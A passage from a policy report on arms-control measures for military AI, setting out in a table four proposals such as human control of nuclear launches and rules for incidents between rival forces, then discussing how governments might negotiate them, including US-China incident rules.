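| Human control of nuclear launches | Nuclear-armed states | A person makes the final decision | False alarms that mislead that person |
| No autonomous or cyber attacks on nuclear forces | At least the United States, Russia and China | Less reason to fear a disarming strike | Clashes between other forces |
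| Incident rules | Rivals whose forces meet | Fewer fights that nobody ordered | Deliberate attacks |
| A ban on autonomous weapons that target people | As many states as possible | Protection for civilians and for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering | Combat between machines |

Governments could negotiate these measures as one package or separately. In a package, a country that gives up more on one point can gain on another. But under a consensus rule, a package also lets one government hold up everything, as Russia did in Geneva over the word "negotiate". Péczeli suggests borrowing from the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, where states chose from a menu of commitments known as "gift baskets". A menu can bring in sceptical governments, but they will tend to choose whichever commitment constrains them least, which in this table is probably the promise about launches.

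Incident rules would be the most useful addition to what Washington and Beijing have already said. They would not require either side to give up any weapons, and each navy could see whether the other was following them. The memorandum on military crises that China's foreign ministry announced in September would be a natural place for them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
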